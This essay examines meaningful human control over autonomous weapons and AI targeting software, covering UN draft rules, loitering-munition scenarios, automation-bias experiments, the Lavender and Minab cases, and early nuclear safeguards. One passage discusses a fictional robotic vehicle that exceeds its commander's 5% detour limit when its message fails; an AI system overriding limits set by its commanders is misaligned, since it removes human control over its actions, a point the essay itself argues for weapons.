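An officer can refuse a wrongful strike, or catch a mistaken one, only if she knows what the strike will do and has the time and authority to stop it. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and diplomats have tried to turn those conditions into a weapons standard called meaningful human control. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, introduced the term that year in a report on autonomy in British weapons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Within a year, meaningful human control was a central theme of UN talks.

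The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that exists only on paper. Article 36 gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation. But the word doesn't specify how much more control she would need, and the United States has criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous.

### What the definitions ask for

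In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a definition of meaningful human control that concentrates on the people using the weapon. They said users should make informed, conscious decisions about its use, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon should also be designed and tested, and its users trained, so that they can control it effectively. Scharre had worked on the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, and Horowitz later handled its 2023 revision.

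These conditions mainly protect people against error. A commander who is well informed, chooses deliberately and uses a well-tested bomb meets them even when destroying a bakery to starve a town.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a more philosophical approach, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to machines and the people around them, and arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

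A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour changes when the relevant reasons change. If doctors move their patients from a hospital to a school and a program keeps protecting the empty hospital, it is not tracking those reasons, unless somebody notices and updates its list. Tracing requires that at least one designer or user of the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for the results. An army lacks such a person if its engineers understand the software but not how crews use it, and its commanders give the orders without understanding the software.

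Whether a strike satisfies tracking depends on whose reasons the weapon has to follow. The strike on the bakery does if only the commander's reasons count, but not if the weapon has to follow the reasons a decent person would act on. Under that second standard, someone other than the commander needs the power to stop the strike.

The ICRC has focused on limits that an officer can check before launch. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the others by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. These limits are cruder than a philosophical definition, but checking whether a mission lasts ten minutes is much easier than checking whether an officer was properly informed.

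### From design to review

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has drawn up a more detailed list in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December that covers a weapon's whole life cycle. The draft is not binding, and a conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to the ICRC (2026).

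Under the draft, states should design a weapon so that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even by learning during the mission, and so that its users can understand its displays. Testers should try the weapon in realistic simulations of the places where the army expects to use it. Lawyers should review it before deployment and again after any change that significantly affects how it picks targets.

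Crews and commanders need training in what the weapon can and cannot do. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. On a reasonable reading, an operator must know, for example, that the classifier confuses launchers with cranes when the sun is low, but doesn't have to follow its arithmetic.

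The December draft omitted an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for restoring it. By September the draft again included such provisions, and the group's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them.

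Planning matters most for a weapon that picks its own targets. Its user supplies only a target profile, a general description such as "truck-mounted launcher". According to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the user does not choose or know which target the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. The UN draft would therefore have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. A human also has to assess whether its use meets the army's legal obligations. Because this assessment usually happens before launch, the human's approval has to cover every attack that the limits allow.

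The draft's provision on aborting an attack does not require that people be able to stop the weapon. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A weapon that nobody can call back therefore complies if it shuts itself down at the end of its flight.

States must be able to investigate and respond to incidents that may have broken the law of war. But the draft does not explicitly require anyone to keep the records investigators would need, such as those showing what the weapon detected and what the approving officer knew.

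### Ten minutes over the sea, six hours over a town

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Suppose an army has one that can fly for six hours and uses a camera to look for missile boats or truck-mounted rocket launchers. Once launched, it attacks without further human approval.

An officer first sends the munition to search a ten-kilometre square of open sea for ten minutes. A patrol aircraft has just seen an enemy missile boat there and no other vessel within 20 kilometres of the square. Even a speedboat travelling at 100 km/h would cover only about 17 kilometres in ten minutes, so the officer knows at launch that no other boat can arrive before the munition has attacked or shut down.

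She then sends an identical munition to search for launchers over a town from six in the morning until noon. The streets are empty at launch, but by eight people are queuing at the bakery. A launcher might park beside them at ten past eight, or in an empty yard at half past eleven. The officer has to decide at six whether the civilian harm would be excessive, without knowing which of these attacks she is approving.

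The longer mission also gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles for a launcher, and 500 vehicles an hour pass under its camera. If errors are independent and no real launcher turns up first, the chance that it attacks an ordinary vehicle is about 0.8% in ten minutes. Over six hours, 3,000 vehicles pass, and the chance is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%.

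| Stage | Ten minutes over open sea | Six hours over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Met | Met, since the munition is identical |
| Testing | Met if testers used boats in similar seas | Fails unless testers also used crowded streets |
| Training | Met if the crew knows how it performs at sea | Fails if the crew knows only how it performs at sea |
| Planning | Met, because no other vessel can arrive in time | Fails, because the streets change during the mission |
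| Approval | Met, because the officer can judge the likely attack | Fails, because she can't know who will be near the target |
| Abort | Less important, because the mission ends so soon | Fails if nobody is watching or jamming cuts the link |
| Review | The patrol aircraft can film the attack | Depends on images sent before the munition destroys itself |

The mission over the town has every kind of limit in the UN draft: one type of target, a fixed duration, a boundary and, because the munition can explode only once, a single attack. The draft sets no maximum for any of these, so an officer who treated it as a checklist could tick every item. But the limits are supposed to let the people responsible anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and over the town they don't. A better test is whether the facts that justified the launch will stay true for as long as the weapon can attack.

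By that test, neither the sea nor the short duration is enough by itself. A ferry travelling at 40 km/h covers 240 kilometres in six hours, so the aircraft's report would soon be out of date unless the aircraft kept watching. Ten minutes over the town might be acceptable if another drone showed that the launcher was in a closed yard with nobody nearby, and if the munition could attack only inside that yard. In 2021 the ICRC suggested a stricter limit, confining autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, which would normally rule out using them over a town.

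The army could also have the munition send a picture to an operator and wait for her approval. She would then see the queue. But if the enemy jammed the link, the munition could not attack, and the launcher might go on to shell the barracks.

### When a person approves every strike

An officer using a decision-support system approves each target, but that approval alone may not put her in control. The July 2024 version of the UN text set a stricter test, counting a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation. Article 36 welcomed this as a way to close loopholes, but the December 2025 version doesn't contain that sentence.

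The definition that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 may also cover some targeting software as part of a weapon. It describes a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that networked sensors and software might count as part of a weapon merely because they could send data to an autonomous one. On that reading, a program that sends targets sometimes to officers and sometimes straight to an armed drone might need a legal review, while one that only ever sends them to officers probably would not.

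For software of that second kind, control depends on whether the officer could have refused approval. Liu and Xu similarly argue that a doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis must be able to change it, and that her correction must take effect. An officer likewise needs some evidence that did not come from the software, enough time to compare it with the software's output, and permission to refuse without damaging her career. Her refusal must also stop the strike, not just delay it while the software sends the target to other officers until one approves.

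An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes how little time an officer may have to judge a recommendation from software. In its example, software supplied by an ally recommends one of seven targets on a list at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The commander has never met the allied analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target. He authorises the strike and thinks about it for six months.

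If 0.94 is an accurate probability, about six in every hundred recommendations with that score are wrong. If all seven targets had the same score and errors were independent, the chance that all seven were right would be 0.94^7, or about 65%.

The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer: whether the unit can verify the target independently of the AI, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, whether Australian rules allow the strike, and what the commander would ask if he had ten more seconds. The questions are good, especially the one about verification, but the legal officer has only 30 seconds, or six seconds per question. The script would help most if he had gathered the answers before the recommendation arrived, or if an unanswered question automatically postponed the strike.

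The article also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes. He would add little if he looked at the same screen as the first, because the same error would probably mislead both officers. Having his own video of the street would make him much more useful. Another proposal is to flag recommendations based on suspect data, but the flag "does not stop the strike". It changes only the paperwork and the later review, so it makes mistakes easier to investigate without giving the commander more control over them.

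Armies can do much to make human control meaningful before an officer has to decide on a strike in 90 seconds. Designers can show officers the evidence against a target beside the evidence for it. Testers can assess officers and software together, because officers may miss the errors that even accurate software makes. Instructors can make officers practise rejecting recommendations. Officers also need a way to cancel a strike they have approved if a crowd then gathers at the target.

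Planners also have to provide enough officers to approve targets. The American campaign in Iran struck about one target every three minutes. One officer approving every target would have had about three minutes for each, while ten officers on duty at once would have had about half an hour per target. We therefore can't tell from a campaign's pace alone whether anyone was in control.

Reviewers should look at rejected recommendations as well as strikes. An office that never rejects anything may have excellent software or inattentive officers, and reviewers can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Planting a few recommendations known to be wrong would help them find out.

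### How governments word the standard

The same article on The Cove quotes the American, British and NATO standards. The last row of the table comes from the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered on behalf of 42 states.

| Who | Wording | What it most clearly calls for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | A decision, which may come before launch |
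| Britain, military AI rules (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Supervision |
| Britain, wider policy | "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement" | Involvement that amounts to control |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply" | A careful decision and someone who answers for it |
| 42 states | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A decision and power over what follows |

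The Cove gives the 42 states' phrase as "meaningful human control", but Brazil read out different wording. Thirty-nine treaty parties and three observer states joined the statement; the United States and Britain did not. Sixteen of those treaty parties are NATO members, so they evidently see no conflict between the two wordings. Two months later, a written version had 42 parties and two observers, according to Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025).

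Every version contains the word "appropriate", and none sets a limit in minutes or square kilometres. The versions differ more in whether they refer to judgment, oversight or control. The officer who launched the munition over the town at six in the morning could say that she had used her judgment, and she would certainly be responsible. She would find it harder to claim oversight if nobody was watching the munition, and harder still to claim control at half past eleven. Critics of that mission would therefore have the strongest case under the 42 states' wording, although a government determined to allow it could argue that the context made a single decision at launch appropriate.

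In September 2026 the experts changed the wording to "control and human judgment". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

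### Control or command

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who studied how armed forces select targets, argued in 2019 that people debating meaningful human control tend to picture one person controlling one weapon, when armed forces actually spread control across many people. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb at coordinates chosen by others may never see the target, and relies on analysts, lawyers and planners to have checked it. If control requires the operator to be fully informed, the pilot lacks it, though few people would call the strike uncontrolled.

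Ekelhof is right that armies spread control across many people, but someone then has to combine what each of them knows. Suppose an analyst knows about the queue, a planner knows the size of the blast, and the commander knows how much the launcher matters. Nobody can weigh the harm against the advantage until one person has all three facts. The tracing condition allows this kind of shared work because the responsible person it requires must understand the system but need not be the one who releases the bomb.

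*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains her purpose and sets limits, then lets her subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues think she could direct capable machines in much the same way. They argue that continuous control needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

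This disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Their own definition of meaningful human control does not require anyone to steer the machine remotely. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the chair of the UN talks also asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects a target. If limits set before launch count as control, so does much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command.

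A real difference appears in their main example, a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then makes a detour necessary that would add 7%, but the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the trip is to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves when he learns of it.

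A weapon should keep to its limits even when exceeding them would serve its commander's purpose. Suppose a loitering munition has orders to search for ten minutes and loses its radio link just as it detects a launcher. If it carries on for another five minutes because its commander's purpose was to destroy launchers, people may have come out into the street by then. Shutting down when its time is up usually spares whoever is below. Exceeding limits to serve the purpose of an order seems sensible for an ambulance, because its patient may die if it stops to wait for permission.

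Mission command also depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not apply to machines as it does to people. They suggest that a commander can instead have confidence in a machine, based on training, testing and certification. That confidence may be enough for letting a machine drive around a fallen tree. But a human crew given discretion also has the chance to notice the queue and hold their fire, and confidence that the munition can recognise a launcher does not replace that chance.

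## Whether operators can check the machine's advice in the time they have

An officer who approves targets from a decision-support system may see only what the software puts on her screen, and it can fill the screen faster than she can read. Critics mostly worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Psychologists also study algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either can lead an officer to bomb a bread van, if she trusts software that mislabels it as a launcher or ignores software that labels it correctly.

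### Volunteers and a second opinion

In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave a second opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it was extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its answer was right.

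People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed them more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well during practice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI also varied with knowledge of AI. It was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If they are right, a short briefing on AI could make operators less careful than no briefing. But they measured knowledge that people already had, so the pattern may have other causes.

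The adviser was often right, and changing an answer was then correct, so the 23% is not a rate of automation bias.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported more alarming numbers in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random.

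| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had introduced itself as fallible. When it agreed with people, they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement gave them no information.

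Deferring to the robot made some sense for participants who thought it was more accurate than they were. Suppose a participant thinks she is right 65% of the time and the robot 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.13), or about 68%, so she should change her answer. In the second experiment, participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe in its competence without any evidence, and nobody gave them feedback that could have corrected it. An officer with new software is in much the same position unless somebody tells her how often it has been wrong.

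Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating such studies with soldiers. Several teams have since tested soldiers or cadets, with more reassuring results.

### Cadets, trainee officers and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, while this description made little difference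 to the civilians. Training may explain these differences, but the study cannot prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so there were about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, where keeping the original answer did not mean rejecting the advice.

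For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops with a rifle, a pistol, a camera or a phone. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot. Some clips had labels like those produced by recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be inaccurate, but they also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves.

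The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations, but he objects that legal scholars often assume automation bias without testing for it.

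His objection is fair, but an officer can distrust software without catching its mistakes. If she rejects one in five of its targets at random, she will stop a fifth of the wrong strikes and a fifth of the right ones, so the share of wrong strikes among those she approves won't change. Extra detail can also mislead her. If three database entries describe a school as a barracks, an explanation that lists them makes the strike look better supported than it is.

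Machines can influence people's values as well as their view of the facts. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. They then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice, including 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choices anyway. But an officer whose software presents each strike as a way to save soldiers may start to weigh civilian deaths differently without making any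 factual mistake.

There is less evidence about serving senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more if it had non-lethal uses, some human control and international oversight. The survey did not test whether they would notice the AI's errors.

These experiments differ too much to yield a single rate of automation bias. Plausibly, people depend on a machine when they have little other information. The robot swayed most decisions by Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory to rely on, while the labels made little difference to the Australian trainees, who could watch the man's hands. An officer who sees only coordinates, a label and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants, even if she is well trained.

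### One crew misread good data, another trusted bad data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier. Investigators later found from the recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had identified it as a fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

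The Navy's inquiry suggests that the system had the right data, but frightened crewmen misread them, and the captain acted on what they called out. Kahn and colleagues describe the incident slightly differently, as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification.

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, received no reply from the Tornado's identification system, and fired, believing they were defending themselves. Horowitz and Kahn describe both Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and say the Army's practice of defaulting to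 automatic settings made the accidents more likely. British investigators also criticised the training, which had not prepared the crew to recognise false alarms.

Training both crews to trust their machines more might have stopped the Vincennes from shooting down the airliner, but the Patriot crew would still have fired on the Tornado. Training them to trust the machines less might have saved only the Tornado. An independent source of evidence could have helped in either case. Officers on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same airliner and did not consider it a threat. The Patriot battery was operating without its normal communications equipment. But with a minute or two to decide, a crew can use a second source only if it is already connected and somebody is already watching it.

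### A thousand targets

Officers who approve targets for planned strikes usually have more time than a Patriot crew, and their commanders can choose how much of it to use. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each can review the whole list in 5.6 hours. At 20 minutes each, she would need 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work.

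Suppose also that a 20-second review catches 10% of the errors and a 20-minute review catches 60%. These rates are invented, but an experiment on radiologists suggests they are not absurd. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right reading 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%.

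| How officers review 1,000 targets | Staff time | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 5.6 hours | 10 | 90 |
| 20 minutes each | 333 hours | 60 | 40 |
| 20 minutes for the 300 most doubtful, 20 seconds for the rest | 104 hours | 50 | 50 |

The slow review prevents 50 more wrong strikes than the fast one and takes about 328 more hours, so preventing each additional wrong strike takes about six and a half hours of an officer's time. That time is worth little compared with a missile, let alone the lives of the people it could kill. An army could finish the slow review within a day with 42 officers, each working eight hours.

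The table's last row assumes that the software gives doubtful targets low scores, so that 80 of the 100 errors are among the 300 targets with the lowest scores. Sorting the list by score saves more than two-thirds of the time and still catches most of the errors that the slow review would. But it fails when a wrong target gets a high score. For example, a school that every database lists as a barracks would get a high score and only a 20-second review.

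The table also does not account for fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The software's cues had not improved detection even when the participants were alert. An officer may judge her nine-hundredth target much less accurately than her ninth without realising it.

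### Lavender and the dispute over 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The magazine also reported that the army adopted the system widely after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct.

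If these figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, the review would take about 51 officers a month of eight-hour days, and a large army could spare that many. A short review would then have been a policy choice rather than a technical necessity. Twenty minutes might still be too little to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group, since that can depend on months of intelligence.

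The army denied the main claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* on Israeli practice describes standing procedures for confirming that a target is military and for limiting harm to civilians, and says only a commander may decide to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They rely on a later *Washington Post* investigation and conclude that the real issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

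Outsiders cannot easily settle this. +972's sources were anonymous and may have described only some units, while the army has an interest in denying their account. Both accounts could be partly true, because a written procedure sets out what officers should do and the sources described what officers did.

Both versions, however, make the psychology of individual officers less important than most writing on automation bias suggests. If commanders decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, or told an officer to check only whether the target was a man, she was carrying out their policy when she approved wrong names. Better training would not have helped her much. The apparent machine errors may then be closer to a wrongful authorised order, because the commanders knew roughly how many innocent people were on the list when they approved its use.

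### Maven and the school at Minab

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, an American commander, wrote on 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran. In the same post, he wrote that AI can turn work that used to take hours or even days into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), which quotes his post, also reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had earlier used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003.

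An army can use the time AI saves to check the machine's advice or to attack more targets. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles the details and people concentrate on larger questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. The pace of the American campaign in Iran suggests that much of the saved time went into striking more targets, although pace alone cannot show how carefully officers checked them.

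The Pentagon's revised targeting manual reportedly lets AI start some steps itself, which could make checking harder. Officers would have to work at the software's pace unless the manual, which is unpublished, limits how many targets the software may send to each officer.

The mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, has become the main example of what can go wrong. Within a month, the Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) linked the strike to the Pentagon's use of AI and reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

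The evidence that AI played a part is weaker than such coverage implies. According to NOTUS, the school was apparently labelled a military facility because of old data. American forces also used Maven extensively in that war. None of this establishes that Maven or any other AI proposed the school as a target, that an officer believed the label because software displayed it, or that the officer had too little time to check it.

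People have made similar mistakes without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office but had its location wrong, and the databases used to check the target did not show that the embassy had moved to that site. Several reviewers missed the mistake because they all relied on the same outdated information. A recent photograph of the entrance might have revealed it, but another 20 minutes with those databases would not have.

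Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning is reasonable, but the calculation with 1,000 targets supports it better than the Minab strike does, at least until investigators show how the school got onto the target list.

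Fast targeting could also make war far more destructive, even if operators checked carefully and every target were lawful. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find more. He imagines analysts who identify 100 lawful targets a year and software that identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest, among other remedies, presuming that a strike based on such software is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number. This would restrain commanders who want to attack everything they can, but it might also encourage the enemy to hide among civilians.

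### Whether unaided people do better, and how to find out

Defenders of these systems reply that people also make mistakes without them. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and the Belgrade bombing happened without AI. Even in Holbrook's experiments, people were wrong in 28% to 35% of cases before they heard the robot's opinion. So the software's error rate means little until we know how often analysts would have been wrong without it.

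The reply is strong when the number of strikes stays the same. Suppose analysts working without the software get 20% of their targets wrong. In the earlier example, only about 9% of the approved targets (90 of 990) are wrong, even with a 20-second review. But if the analysts could find only 100 targets in the time the software takes to find 1,000, they would cause 20 wrong strikes instead of 90. Whether the software's additional strikes justify 70 more mistakes depends on what those strikes achieve, such as destroying launchers that were about to shell a barracks, and that is partly a moral judgement.

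An army could find out how its own officers compare. For each proposed target, it would have to record:

- what or who proposed it, with the date of the data behind it;
- how long an officer looked at it, and which evidence she opened;
- what she decided, and whether anyone overruled her;
- what investigators later found at the site.

It would need the same records for targets that analysts found without software. Investigators would also have to examine a random sample of rejected targets to learn how often officers reject good advice. The incident repository that a Senate committee has proposed would collect some of the failures, but investigators couldn't use it to work out how often failures happen.

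Even complete records could be misleading, because officers probably spend longer on difficult targets. The records might therefore show more errors after long reviews than after short ones, and a careless reader could conclude that haste is safer. To avoid this, an army could randomly assign officers old cases in which the truth is known, giving some officers 20 seconds per target, some three minutes and some 20 minutes. Half of each group would work without the software. Officers may take more care when they know it is a test, so the results would show how well they can check targets rather than how well they usually do.

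In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urge American legislators to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and how they protect civilians. Legislators with security clearances could ask when officers opened and approved each file. The Israeli army could release similar figures for Lavender without naming anyone on the list. If most files stayed open for 20 seconds and nobody had worked on them before, the army's claim that analysts verified each target independently would be very hard to believe. A 20-second viewing alone would not prove that nobody had studied the target, because a colleague might have spent days preparing the file.

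## How nuclear weapons were guarded against accident and unauthorised use

If officers cannot reliably check a machine, an army can put limits around it instead. Engineers and officers have had to do this with nuclear weapons since 1945, because a bomb has no judgement. The American effort is the best documented, and enough accidents have happened to test most of the safeguards.

The basic requirement is that a nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president orders its use and never otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the two requirements positive and negative control. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, points out that they can conflict.

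Suppose a bomb can explode only if a switch closes. The switch closes by accident once in 1,000 times and sticks open once in 100 times when the crew needs it. If engineers add an identical switch and require both to close, the chance of an accident falls to one in a million, but the chance of a dud rises to about 2%. If they instead wire the bomb so that either switch is enough, the chance of a dud falls to one in 10,000, but an accident becomes twice as likely as with one switch. More elaborate wiring can reduce both risks, but it adds weight, expense and upkeep.

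Safeguards can also take time to undo, which can delay a weapon's use. In 1959 General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, wrote that safety had to be balanced against "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". In a study the same month, Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, concluded that keeping the weapons ready made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Both documents appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

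### Civilian custody

At first, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had peacetime custody of nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Early bombs had their nuclear material in a removable capsule, which a crew inserted before use, usually in flight. The commission could therefore keep complete bombs out of military hands by holding the capsules while the armed forces held the casings. If an aircraft carrying only a casing crashed, the casing's conventional explosives might go off, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion.

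The arrangement lasted about a decade. The history attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961, describes how it ended. The commission sent casings to British bases in 1950, and in 1953 President Eisenhower let the military have matching capsules. In 1956 he authorised the automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency, and the commission agreed that military officers could act as its "custodians". By 1961 the commission still controlled less than 10% of the stockpile.

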